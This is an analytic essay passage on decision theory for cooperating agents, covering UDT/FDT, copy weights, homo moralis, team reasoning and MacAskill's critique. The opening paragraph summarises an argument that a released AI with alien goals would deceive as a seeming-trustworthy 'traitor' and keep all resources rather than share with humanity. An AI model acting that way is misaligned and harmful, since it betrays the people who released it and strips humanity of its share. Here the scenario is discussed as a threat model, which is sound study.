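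Soares argued against the hope that a powerful AI with goals unlike ours would leave humanity a share of the universe because of its decision theory. The AI would gain by honouring such a bargain only if people's decision to release it depended on whether this particular AI would honour it. If people cannot follow its reasoning and release it because it seems to have an even chance of being trustworthy, they would also have released a traitor that looked the same to them, so the AI's best response is to keep everything. It could still cooperate with another AI able to read its reasoning in full. Sharing a decision theory is therefore not enough for cooperation, because each side's choice must also depend on what the other will actually do.

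LaVictoire and colleagues built a program, PrudentBot, that treats its partners in this way. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the same opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, whose code is different, but defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues defend this treatment of CooperateBot by comparing it to how people treat a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" in a sense, because it could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. PrudentBot can exploit bad play, as Binmore asked, and still cooperates with some programs unlike itself. In his own analysis of programs that can read each other's code, though, Binmore rejects cooperation in the prisoner's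 dilemma as irrational.

One formula covers both groups. Let b(a) be the action the partner would take on the supposition that the agent chooses a. The agent picks the a that maximises

U(a, b(a)).

Causal decision theorists treat b as constant for every partner, because the agent's act has no effect on the partner's. Defenders of UDT and FDT hold that b(a) = a when the partner is an exact copy with the same input, and that b is constant when nothing connects the two choices. Whenever b is constant, maximising U(a, b(a)) is best response.

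### Chicken against a rock

In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint optimiser who misjudges its partner gets 0 instead of 1. Mistakes can cost much more in chicken, where both drivers may refuse to swerve. Take these payoffs:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The drivers' total payoff is highest, at 4, when exactly one of them swerves. If both can see the same fair coin flip and use it to choose who swerves, each has an expected payoff of 2, which is a natural joint optimum for two similar players.

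Now suppose player 2 is a rock, meaning a player that goes straight whatever the other player does. The left-hand column is no longer possible, so player 1 gets −1 by swerving or −100 by going straight, and it should swerve. If player 1 follows the coin, it goes straight half the time and averages −50.5. If it follows the joint policy in which it goes straight and the other driver swerves, it crashes every time.

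The joint optimiser went wrong by searching through outcomes that its partner's policy rules out, so changing the weights on the two players' utilities would not fix the problem. Once it adds the constraint that player 2 goes straight, its search over pairs of actions becomes a search over its own two actions, which is best response. Any joint optimiser therefore needs a component that checks whether the partner will play its half of the plan and, if not, chooses the best response to what the partner will do instead.

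*Modal Chicken* looks for programs with such a component. They should swerve against themselves, and swerve against anyone else only if the opponent doesn't. With these payoffs, a program that succeeded would get 0 against its copy, −1 against a rock and 5 against a driver that always swerves.

A drawback of best response is that an agent that gives way to every rock rewards drivers who make themselves into rocks, for instance by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. The rock collects 5 from a player that swerves, whereas a driver who agrees to the coin expects only 2. In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky says that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, unless it meets agents that will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms. He adds that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that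 help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

Defenders of UDT can apply this to chicken by asking why the other player is going straight. A boulder rolling down the road would be there whatever the agent's policy was, so the agent should swerve. But a driver who threw away the wheel because the agent was sure to swerve might have kept it if the agent's policy had been different. Against that driver, b is not constant, so swerving is not necessarily the best policy.

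Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the agent can swerve with a probability of 97% instead of always giving way or always crashing. That driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the 2 available from the coin, so the driver does better not to commit. But the agent averages −3.97 in each such encounter, compared with −1 if it always swerves. The lower average is worthwhile only if the policy discourages enough drivers from committing, and it achieves nothing against boulders, so the agent still needs to predict what kind of player it is facing.

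### Several equilibria and trivial differences

When a game has several equilibria, the best-response rule doesn't determine which one to play. In the matching game, Alice's best button depends on what she expects Bob to press, and his depends on what he expects from her, so neither can predict the other's choice without assuming what they are trying to work out. Gold and Colman (2018) conclude in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory cannot explain why players choose the outcome that is best for everyone, even when their interests coincide.

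Binmore writes in *Game Theory* that there is often no purely rational reason to select one equilibrium over another, and he looks to learning and evolution to select one. In one of his models, two robots play the same game repeatedly, and each plays the best reply to how often the other has made each move so far.

In the matching game, a robot would press button 2 only if its partner had done so in more than a third of earlier rounds. If both have pressed it in half of those rounds, they settle on button 2 and win $200 each time. If both have pressed it in only a quarter, they settle on button 1 and win only $100 each time. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their history, and it can be the worse one. Best response to past play may be a good account of how drivers come to keep to one side of the road, but two players who meet only once can't use it because they have no history.

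Best response also gives an awkward result for players who are almost copies. If two programs are identical except for one line that never runs, and each treats the other's action as fixed, both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

Causal decision theorists accept this result, as they do for exact copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the general pattern, in which every member of a group acts rationally and all end up worse off than if they had not. Binmore denies that this is a paradox. He says the game lacks the conditions for rational cooperation, and that the players' failure to cooperate is no more mysterious than people drowning when thrown into Lake Michigan with their feet in concrete.

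Those who want cooperation have to change the game, and Binmore analyses one such change. Before playing, each person openly adopts one of two dispositions, JOHN or CLINT. JOHN always defects, while CLINT cooperates only with someone who has also adopted CLINT. Two CLINTs get 3 each and players in any other pairing get 1 each, so CLINT never does worse than JOHN. Binmore agrees that choosing CLINT is rational in this larger game, but he doesn't think this makes cooperation rational in the original one. He also doubts that people can bind themselves in advance or read one another's commitments reliably. This doubt applies less to programs that can read each other's code, and CLINT works much like CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with copies of itself.

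*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that someone writing the decision algorithm for an agent that will play against its own copy should not make it follow causal decision theory, because both copies will then defect. A causal decision theorist can agree, since writing the algorithm causes both copies' behaviour. The argument therefore supports designing agents that cooperate, but it does not refute the causal view of the agent's later choice.

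Defenders of UDT and FDT reject mutual defection between near-copies. They expect the agents' choices to remain dependent when their code differs only by a line that never runs. Otherwise, their theories would seldom recommend cooperation in practice, because few agents share exactly the same code. Yet in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the agent stops cooperating when its opponent does not share its decision function. Read strictly, that rule cuts the payoff from 7 to 4 as soon as the decision functions differ at all. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is less strict, and calls it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to take the same action as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. An agent that reasons this way needs to know how likely its opponent is to match it, but a rule that treats every different algorithm as a fixed fact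 does not use that probability.

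## The case for weighting one against the other

An agent facing a partly similar partner may be unsure whether to treat it as a copy or as a stranger, and it can put both possibilities into one calculation. With probability p, the copy weight, the partner's choice comes from the same reasoning as the agent's own and so matches it, whatever it is. Otherwise the partner chooses independently, and y stands for what it does in that case. If u(x, y) is the agent's payoff from playing x against y, the value of x is

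V(x) = p · u(x, x) + (1 − p) · u(x, y).

The agent picks the x with the highest value. In a game where the two seats are alike, this is joint optimisation when p is 1 and best response when p is 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) · 3q, where q is the probability that an independent partner cooperates. Defecting has an expected payoff of p + (1 − p)(3q + 1). The first exceeds the second by 3p − 1, so cooperating is at least as good whenever p is 1/3 or more.

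The probability q drops out because defecting against an independent partner gains 1 whatever the partner does. An agent with a copy weight of 1/2 should therefore cooperate even if it is sure an independent partner would defect. It then expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Other payoffs can bring q back in. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Cooperation is at least as good when

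p(R − P) ≥ (1 − p)[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)].

The left side is what the agent gains by cooperating if its partner reasons as it does, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating if its partner is independent.

### Lewis's imperfect replica

It is often more natural to describe similarity by how often two players choose alike. Suppose the partner matches the agent with probability m, whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth mR + (1 − m)S and defecting mP + (1 − m)T, so cooperation is at least as good when

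m ≥ (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold for the match probability m is 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. This is higher than the threshold for the copy weight p because independent players also match some of the time. If an independent partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, m equals (1 + p)/2, so a copy weight of 1/3 gives a match probability of 2/3. A stranger who tosses a coin matches the agent half the time, and an agent that mistook this for a copy weight of 1/2 would cooperate with the stranger for no reason.

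Lewis stated the threshold in 1979 for his version of the dilemma, with prizes of a thousand and a million dollars. He averages the chance that the partner defects if the agent defects and the chance that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates. If the agent's choice is treated as evidence about its partner's, cooperating has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

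At Lewis's stakes the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. In the standard dilemma defecting brings 1 and the partner's cooperation brings 3, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3 again. Lewis's condition is that the copy weight p exceeds r. With a million dollars against a thousand, a copy weight just above one in a thousand meets it.

The replica can therefore be a poor one. Lewis observes that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, who may well be reliable enough. But resemblance does not guarantee reliability, since two people who both tend to choose at random would match no more often than chance. A resemblance contributes to p only if it bears on the choice.

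Lewis defects anyway, and uses the threshold only to mark where two conceptions of rationality begin to diverge. *A Case for Cooperation*, an essay on dependence in the prisoner's dilemma, takes the other side. It argues that siblings with similar genes, values and experiences are very unlikely to choose independently, and that a player should count this dependence when comparing actions. In its example, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and two if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves three. With those sentences, the copy weight has to reach 1/2 for silence to do as well as confessing.

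According to the essay, economists object that this approach does not sufficiently separate forming a belief about the partner from making a choice. One suggested that it describes motivated reasoning, in which a player believes the partner will cooperate because that belief is convenient. The essay's response is that its policy wins at games, since both players end up better off.

That reply works for clones, but siblings are a harder case. Suppose a shared upbringing made Alice and Bob either both trusting or both wary, with equal probability, and that trusting people cooperate 90% of the time and wary people 10%. To an observer who doesn't know how they were brought up, Bob cooperates with probability 0.82 if Alice does and 0.18 if she doesn't. The copy weight is the difference, 0.64, which is well above 1/3. But if Alice already knows she is trusting, Bob cooperates with probability 0.9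 whatever she does, so her copy weight is zero and she should defect. The essay notes that the players' choices can be independent once their common background is known. The copy weight should include only the resemblance that remains after the agent accounts for what it knows about itself.

### A stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma a high copy weight leads the agent away from its best response. In a stag hunt it can help the agent decide which of two best responses to make. Let each hunter get 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. If q is now the chance that an independent partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth

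4[p + (1 − p)q]

and hunting hare is worth 3. Stag is therefore at least as good when the total chance of company, p + (1 − p)q, is 3/4 or more.

| Copy weight p | Lowest q at which stag is at least as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 or more | 0 |

An agent with no copy weight must rely entirely on what it knows about its partner to be confident enough to hunt stag. With a copy weight of p = 1/2, the agent can hunt stag even if a partner acting independently is as likely to hunt hare as stag. Once p reaches 3/4, stag is the right choice even if every independent partner hunts hare.

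The weighted rule also picks an action here, where causal reasoning leaves the choice open. Suppose that p is 1/2 and q is 0.6. A causal decision theorist who expects to hunt stag will think there is an 80% chance that the partner does too, and so will hunt stag. One who expects to hunt hare will think there is only a 30% chance that the partner hunts stag, and so will hunt hare. Causal reasoning therefore supports whichever action the player already expects to take. The weighted rule gives stag a value of 3.2 and hare a value of 3, so it selects stag.

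In Slepnev's matching game, a weight of 1/2 on the partner being a copy is enough to make the $200 button at least as good as the $100 button, no matter which button an independent partner would press.

### The same formula as a preference

Economists arrived at this formula by a different route. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked what preferences evolution would favour in people who meet in pairs to play a game. They gave the name homo moralis to someone whose utility is

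u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where π is the material payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the person is purely selfish. At κ = 1 the person does whatever would be best if everyone did it. The formula is the weighted rule with κ in place of p, but κ expresses what the person cares about. Someone with a high κ need not believe that the partner will choose alike.

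In the model, evolution selects preferences by the payoffs they lead to. Nearly everyone in a large population is a resident, with one type of preference, and a few mutants have another. Nobody can see a partner's type, and each type plays the best reply, given its own preferences, to the mix of partners it meets. Who meets whom may depend on type. The index of assortativity, σ, is the chance that a resident's partner is a resident minus the chance that a mutant's partner is a resident, as the share of mutants approaches zero. It is zero under random matching and one half between siblings who each inherit their type from one parent at random.

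The main theorem says that homo moralis with κ equal to σ is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently, provided that it has a unique best reply to each strategy it might settle on. The reason is short. Suppose the residents all play x and so earn π(x, x). A rare mutant playing z meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so it earns

(1 − σ) · π(z, x) + σ · π(z, z).

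This is the utility that residents with κ = σ would get by switching to z. They chose x, the only action that maximises this utility, so the mutant must earn less.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a rare cooperator among defectors earns 3σ while the defectors earn 1. A rare defector among cooperators earns 4 − 3σ while the cooperators earn 3. Cooperation therefore spreads and survives when σ is above 1/3, the same value the copy weight has to reach.

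Alger and Weibull also prove a converse. If mutants of every kind can appear, a type that settles on a single strategy is unstable when homo moralis with κ = σ would not settle on that strategy. The converse concerns behaviour, so purely selfish people can survive in the prisoner's dilemma when σ is below 1/3, because they and homo moralis both defect. Evolutionary stability doesn't guarantee the better equilibrium, since in the stag hunt a population of homo moralis can settle on hare as well as on stag until σ reaches 3/4.

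These results give some support to the weighted rule. They show that when σ describes how partners are matched, rare rivals cannot outdo agents who act on a weight equal to σ. A causal decision theorist can accept this, since a mutant's type causes its behaviour and the matching process determines whom it meets. But the theorem does not establish that a particular player has reason to cooperate when that player already has a partner and their choice will not change the population.

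The two readings also lead to different behaviour when an agent learns about its partner. Alger and Weibull give an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. Two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 2 and the one who chose action 2 gets 1. A visitor comes to a country where everyone always plays action 1.

A moral visitor (κ = 1) tosses a coin between the actions, because that is the best rule for everyone to follow, and earns 0.5 on average while the local partner earns 1. Both do better if the visitor is selfish and plays action 2, since the visitor then earns 1 and the local partner earns 2. A visitor using the weighted rule as a rule about beliefs would see that the locals play action 1 whatever anyone else does, so it would lower p to zero and play action 2. An agent that treated its copy weight as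 a fixed preference could not adapt this way.

### Shared dice and independent dice

The coin in that example matters because u(x, x) is ambiguous when an agent randomises. Its copy might share the coin and get the same result, or it might flip its own coin with the same probabilities. Alger and Weibull assume the flips are independent. If a homo moralis considers cooperating with probability x, it imagines a partner who also cooperates with probability x but whose result can differ from its own.

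Let a copy cooperate with probability x in a prisoner's dilemma. With shared dice, the copy term is

xR + (1 − x)P.

With independent dice it is

x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P.

In the standard dilemma, two players who each cooperate with probability x expect a payoff of 1 + 2x whether their dice are shared or independent, so the threshold weight for cooperating is the same, 1/3. The results differ in an example of Alger and Weibull's with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. At a weight of 0.6, an agent with shared dice should always cooperate, whatever an independent partner does. With independent dice, two players with that weight settle on cooperating with probability 7/8.

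Under shared dice, the copy defects whenever the agent does, so a 1% chance of defecting lowers the agent's expected payoff against a copy by 0.02. Under independent dice, both rarely defect at once, and the same 1% chance lowers it by only about 0.01. The gain from defecting against an independent partner can outweigh this smaller loss. In this game, homo moralis always defects when κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates when κ is at least 2/3. Between those values, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ).

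The right reading depends on where the randomness comes from. Two runs of a program started from the same random seed get the same dice rolls, while two runs that draw on noise in separate machines get independent ones. Hofstadter's rule for the billion-dollar offer relies on independent rolls. If all twenty people got the same roll, either all of them would reply or none would, and nobody would be paid.

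Players who can tell their roles apart may not need to randomize their actions. If the players in Rubinstein's example toss separate coins, each gets 3/4 on average. Alger and Weibull describe an institution that randomly assigns the roles of player 1 and player 2, so that x can be a rule covering both roles. Two players with κ = 1 can then follow "action 1 as player 1, action 2 as player 2", which gives them 3/2 each on average. UDT 1.1 solves Dai's two-number problem the same way, except that the copies also share a way of choosing between two equally good rules.

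### Team reasoning with unreliable members

Homo moralis is easy to confuse with an altruist, who adds a fraction α of the partner's payoff to their own. In the standard dilemma, the two have the same threshold for cooperating. The altruist cooperates when α is at least 1/3, because cooperating lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The two differ in the stag hunt when the partner is certain to hunt hare. Even a complete altruist then hunts hare, because hunting stag alone would lower their own payoff by 3 without helping the partner, but a homo moralis with κ above 3/4 hunts stag.

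Theories of team reasoning combine concern for both players' payoffs with something closer to joint optimisation. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes a team reasoner as someone who asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would best serve the team's objective, and does their own part.

Adding up the payoffs does not guarantee cooperation if each player still asks "What should I do?" Gold and Sugden consider a dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 in which each player separately tries to maximise the average payoff. Mutual cooperation scores 8, mutual defection 6, and one player cooperating alone 5. Both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria, so each player still has to guess what the other will do. Team reasoners treat the pair as a single agent and choose the combination that scores 8. Gold and Sugden accept Binmore's argument that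 a player who asks "What should I do?" must defect, but deny that a player has to ask that question.

Bacharach (1999) allowed for uncertainty about which team, if any, a player reasons for. In his later account, circumspect team reasoning, each player independently has probability ω of seeing the game as a problem "for us". He compared this to a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A player who sees the game this way belongs to the team, has some sense of how likely others are to do the same, and follows the plan that is best for the team given that some players won't take part. Everyone else reasons as an individual.

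Let uC be the team's payoff when both players cooperate, uF when only one does and uD when neither does. If members cooperate and non-members defect, the team expects

ω² · uC + 2ω(1 − ω) · uF + (1 − ω)² · uD.

If the team's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, then in the standard prisoner's dilemma uC is 6, uF is 4 and uD is 2. The formula gives 2 + 4ω for cooperating in both seats. Defecting gives 2 and cooperating in only one seat gives 2 + 2ω, so cooperating in both is best at every positive ω. In the stag hunt, the corresponding sums are 8, 3 and 6. Hunting stag when non-members hunt hare gives 6 − 6ω + 8ω², which beats the 6 from hunting hare only when ω is above 3/4.

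These thresholds can be set beside those of a self-interested agent that uses the weighted rule and expects an independent partner to defect or hunt hare:

| Game | Self-interested agent needs p of at least | Team reasoner needs ω of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | 1/3 | any positive value |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6, 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 3/4 | 3/4 |

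The thresholds differ most in the standard dilemma. A lone cooperator loses 1 and the defecting partner gains 3, which the team counts as a net gain of 2. When ω is 1%, a team reasoner still cooperates, though its own expected payoff is only 0.03 and defecting would have given it at least 1. In the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter loses 3 and the partner gains nothing, so concern for the partner makes no difference and the thresholds are the same.

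The stag hunt also shows that a plan's value can depend on whether it is evaluated before or after a player learns that they are on the team, which matters to updateless agents. Bacharach's formula evaluates a plan using the probabilities that held before anyone knew who would see the game as a team problem. But a player reasoning about the plan knows that they are on the team. If that player updates on this, their partner is a member with probability ω, so hunting stag is worth 8ω + 3(1 − ω) to the team. This exceeds the 6 from hunting hare when ω is above 3/5. At ω = 0.7, the plan to hunt stag is worth 5.72 before the update, which is less than hare, and 6.5 after it.

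The same reversal occurs in Psy-Kosh's problem of the ten potential deciders. "Nay" is best beforehand, but someone who learns that they are a decider should think the coin probably fell tails, and then "yea" appears to raise $910 for the charity instead of $700. An updateless agent keeps to the plan that was best beforehand, which in the stag hunt is the threshold of 3/4.

Gold (2014) explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* how Bacharach and Sugden disagree about unreliable partners. Bacharach accepted that a team reasoner would sometimes cooperate with a defector. He wanted to explain one-round experiments in which many people cooperate, many defect, and some cooperators are exploited. He also allowed that a team's objective might harm some of its members, as when followers of a nationalist movement give their lives for it.

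Sugden thinks the purpose of team reasoning is mutual advantage, so nobody should be worse off for taking part. In his version, players act as a team only if each has reason to believe that the others identify with the team and will reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A player who endorses team reasoning makes a commitment in advance, but it has no effect until the player has assurance about the others. That assurance could come from public promises or from long experience of a practice such as giving directions to strangers.

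Sugden's condition protects a player from exploitation, but it requires assurance instead of comparing expected payoffs. In the stag hunt, a player who was 90% sure of their partner would expect 3.6 from stag and 3 from hare, so the weighted rule would recommend stag. Sugden's rule would recommend it only if 90% counts as assurance. The self-interested weighted rule is a compromise between the two versions of team reasoning. It allows some risk of exploitation, but only when the player expects to gain from taking that risk.

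### Can one number describe partial similarity?

The obvious objection to the copy weight, that similarity is too complicated for a single number, is weaker than it looks in a game with two actions. The agent needs to know only two things about its partner, the probability c that the partner cooperates if the agent does and the probability d that the partner cooperates if the agent doesn't. As long as c is at least as large as d, the weighted rule reproduces both exactly, with a copy weight of p = c − d and, when p is below 1, an independent partner who cooperates with probability q = d/(1 − p). In the example of Alice and Bob's upbringing, c is 0.82 and d is 0.18, so the copy weight is 0.64 and the independent partner cooperates half the time.

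So the copy weight and q are enough to settle the choice, but the copy weight alone often isn't. Lewis needed only the copy weight because defecting in his example gains a thousand dollars whatever the partner does, so q drops out. In Gold and Sugden's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 6 against a defector. Cooperating therefore requires a copy weight of at least 1/2 if an independent partner would cooperate, and at least 3/4 if an independent partner would defect. An agent with a copy weight of 0.6 needs some idea of q before it can choose.

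If the partner tends to do the opposite of what the agent does, c is smaller than d and p is negative. The arithmetic still works, but p is no longer a probability.

The complaint is much stronger when there are more than two actions. With k actions, a full description of how the partner's choice varies with the agent's takes k(k − 1) probabilities, but the weighted rule has only k adjustable numbers (p and the k − 1 probabilities that describe an independent partner). With three actions, these counts are 6 and 3, and with ten actions they are 90 and 10.

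Suppose two friends each decide whether to stay at home or go to a park with a north gate and a south gate. Staying at home is worth 3 to each, meeting at the same gate is worth 8 to each, and going without meeting is worth nothing. They think alike about whether to go, so either both go or neither does, but each picks a gate by tossing their own coin. If they go, they meet half the time, so going is worth 4 on average and both should go.

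The friends need one copy weight for whether to go and another for which gate to choose. They always agree about going, which requires p to be 1, but they choose gates independently, which requires p to be 0. If a single weight of 1 is used for both decisions, going appears to be worth 8. If the weight is 0 and the other friend is as likely to stay at home as to go, going appears to be worth only 2, so each stays at home.

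Something similar happens when a policy covers many observations. A partner who has a 0.9 probability of being an exact copy and a partner who agrees with the agent on each input with probability 0.9 look the same in a single decision. If a joint project requires the two to agree on all of ten inputs, it succeeds with probability at least 0.9 when the partner is the possible copy. With the other partner, the probability is only about 0.35 if the agreements are independent. An agent that uses UDT 1.1 therefore needs to know which kind of partner it has.

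The weight can also vary from partner to partner and from game to game. Alger and Weibull imagine graduating classes of a hundred business students. In one class, new teaching about ethics changes the values of forty students on average, and half of all business partnerships are between classmates. If nobody can tell which school a partner attended, σ is about 0.2, which is too low for cooperation in the standard dilemma. If graduates can tell, in the model their degree of morality is about 0.39 toward classmates and zero toward everyone else, so they cooperate only with classmates. More generally, Alger and Weibull expect a person to have a separate degree of morality for each kind of interaction, high within the family and low in an anonymous market.

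In their model the weight depends only on how people meet, whereas Bacharach's ω also depends on the payoffs of the game. Gold and Sugden explain that a player who notices the common interest in a prisoner's dilemma may see it as a problem for the team, while one who notices the chance of a double-cross may not. Bacharach expected games of pure common interest, such as the matching game, to prompt team reasoning more reliably. If he was right, an agent's estimate of the copy weight from one game may be wrong in another, even with the same partner.

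The partner may also be using the weighted rule, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose two programs differ only in their estimates of p, which are 0.32 and 0.34. In the standard dilemma, these estimates fall on either side of the 1/3 threshold, so one program defects and the other cooperates and gets nothing. Each program was wrong to expect a match, even though the two are nearly identical.

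The abrupt change at 1/3 is partly due to these payoffs. In Alger and Weibull's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 and independent dice, the probability of cooperating rises gradually with the weight, so a small difference in the estimates produces a small difference in behaviour. Where the change is abrupt, an agent whose estimate is close to the threshold should allow for the chance that its partner's estimate falls on the other side, which is a reason to lower p.

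## Whether one algorithm's choice bears on a different algorithm's

The weighted rule needs a copy weight, which should reflect how closely the partner's choice varies with the agent's own. This is hard to define when the players run different programs that share most of their reasoning. Suppose Alice's algorithm differs from Bob's by a few lines, and neither player can observe or affect the other. If Alice supposes that her algorithm outputs "cooperate", should she change what she expects from Bob's? Defenders of UDT and FDT agree that she should if the algorithms are exact copies. They disagree about similar algorithms, because there are two ways to make the supposition.

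### Intervening and conditioning

One way is to intervene. The agent has a graph whose nodes are facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. To evaluate an option, it sets one node to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of that node, and leaves the rest alone. Judea Pearl developed this operation, written "do", for reasoning about causes. A causal decision theorist sets the node for a physical act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent instead sets the node for F, the output of its decision function, so every system that computes the same function changes with it. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

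E(V | do(F = a)),

where V is its utility.

The other way is to condition. The agent treats "my function outputs a" as a piece of evidence, updates all its beliefs on it, and picks the a with the highest value of

E(V | F = a).

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope for this version. They did not adopt it because nobody had formally defined probabilities conditional on a false statement of logic, and "F = a" is false for every action except the one the agent takes.

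Both methods recommend cooperating with an exact copy. Intervening also works when the partner computes the agent's function, F, unreliably. In the paper's model of Newcomb's problem, a separate node represents whether the predictor is accurate, which has a probability of 99%, so setting F usually changes the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum. The calculators may differ in design, and a cosmic ray may disturb one of them, but one's answer is still a good guide to the other's. Intervening becomes difficult when the two choices don't come from a single function.

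### Two approximations of one theory

Some defenders of UDT argue that this is the normal situation, and that an agent who intervenes will therefore defect in any realistic version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to follow UDT but lack the computing power to follow it exactly. Alice approximates it by sampling possible outcomes, and Bob by using rules of thumb. Their approximations are different functions, so each has its own node in the graph. Both nodes are downstream of a third, the output of ideal UDT, because each player is trying to work out that output, but no arrow runs from Alice's node to Bob's.

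Bob's output therefore stays the same when Alice intervenes on her own, so she defects. Bob reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

Conditioning can give a different answer. Suppose that each approximation matches ideal UDT with probability 0.9, that their errors are independent, and that Alice starts with no idea which action ideal UDT recommends. If her approximation outputs "cooperate", then ideal UDT probably recommends cooperating, so Bob's approximation also outputs "cooperate" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If hers outputs "defect", the probability that he cooperates is 0.18. The table gives the results with the standard payoffs, including those for a third method discussed below.

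| What Alice does | Bob cooperates if she does | Bob cooperates if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on her own output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditions on her own output | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| Acts as if she set the ideal output | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Under these assumptions, conditioning leads to cooperation as long as each approximation is right at least 79% of the time, so the players can differ a good deal. Intervening on one's own output leads to cooperation only if the players are identical.

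The argument holds only if Alice does not already know too much about the common source. Such knowledge weakens the link, as it did for the siblings who were either both trusting or both wary. If Alice is more than about 92% sure that ideal UDT recommends cooperating, she learns little more about it from her own output, and conditioning also recommends defecting. This is awkward because an agent trying to follow UDT is trying to find out what UDT recommends.

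One defense of intervening is that Alice and Bob might happen to use the same approximation, in which case setting her output also sets his. But there are many ways to approximate a theory. If a thousand are equally likely, the chance of a match is one in a thousand, and in the standard dilemma she needs a chance of one in three.

The prisoner's dilemma may be simple enough that both players can work out exactly what UDT recommends, and need to approximate only in harder problems. They would then share a node for easy problems, and intervening on it would preserve cooperation. This is plausible for a textbook game, but less so for a real one, where the players must estimate the payoffs and figure out what kind of partner they have.

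The players might also settle on an obvious standard way to approximate. This would help an agent that intervenes only if the standard specified every detail, and a player with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. A looser standard would still make the players' outputs more alike, but that helps only an agent that conditions.

The third row of the table gives a more promising defence. Alice knows that both approximations derive from ideal UDT, so she could act as if she were setting ideal UDT's output. She would then expect Bob to follow her choice as often as his approximation is accurate. But this is hard to justify. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that an agent controls its twin's algorithm as well as its own "because those are the same algorithm". Alice isn't running ideal UDT, so this reason doesn't justify acting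 as if she set its output.

Conditioning is not guaranteed to succeed either. Designers may give two agents different starting principles, and the agents may develop separately without approximating any common ideal. If their choices are only weakly correlated as a result, both methods will recommend defecting.

### MacAskill's objection

If cooperation depends on whether two processes compute the same function, a tiny difference between them can reverse the advice. William MacAskill makes this a main objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using Newcomb's problem. Suppose that some physical process S, such as a lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put the million in it. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another agent inspects S and puts the million in the box when S indicates that the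 person will take only one. Because an agent is now making a prediction, MacAskill presumes that defenders of FDT will want to recommend taking one box. He finds it arbitrary that the recommendation should change because S's influence passes through an agent.

MacAskill then imagines a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent making predictions. Somewhere in the series, FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. One can build a similar series for the prisoner's dilemma by starting with an exact copy and changing its code one line at a time.

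Defenders of FDT answer the first case by arguing that an agent who merely reads S is still responding to something upstream of the decision, just as the lesion is. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes with or without the agent. This answer does not address the gradual series, in which S turns into a model of the person's own reasoning.

The reply to the series is that sensible decisions often change abruptly. If one hotel's price creeps up past another's, a traveller switches at some point, although no single increase was noticeable. The comparison only partly works, because the two hotels are equally good at the point where the traveller switches, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. But if dependence is all or nothing, the relative values of the options jump. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box goes from being $1,000 worse than taking both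 to being $999,000 better. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating goes from being 1 worse than defecting to being 2 better.

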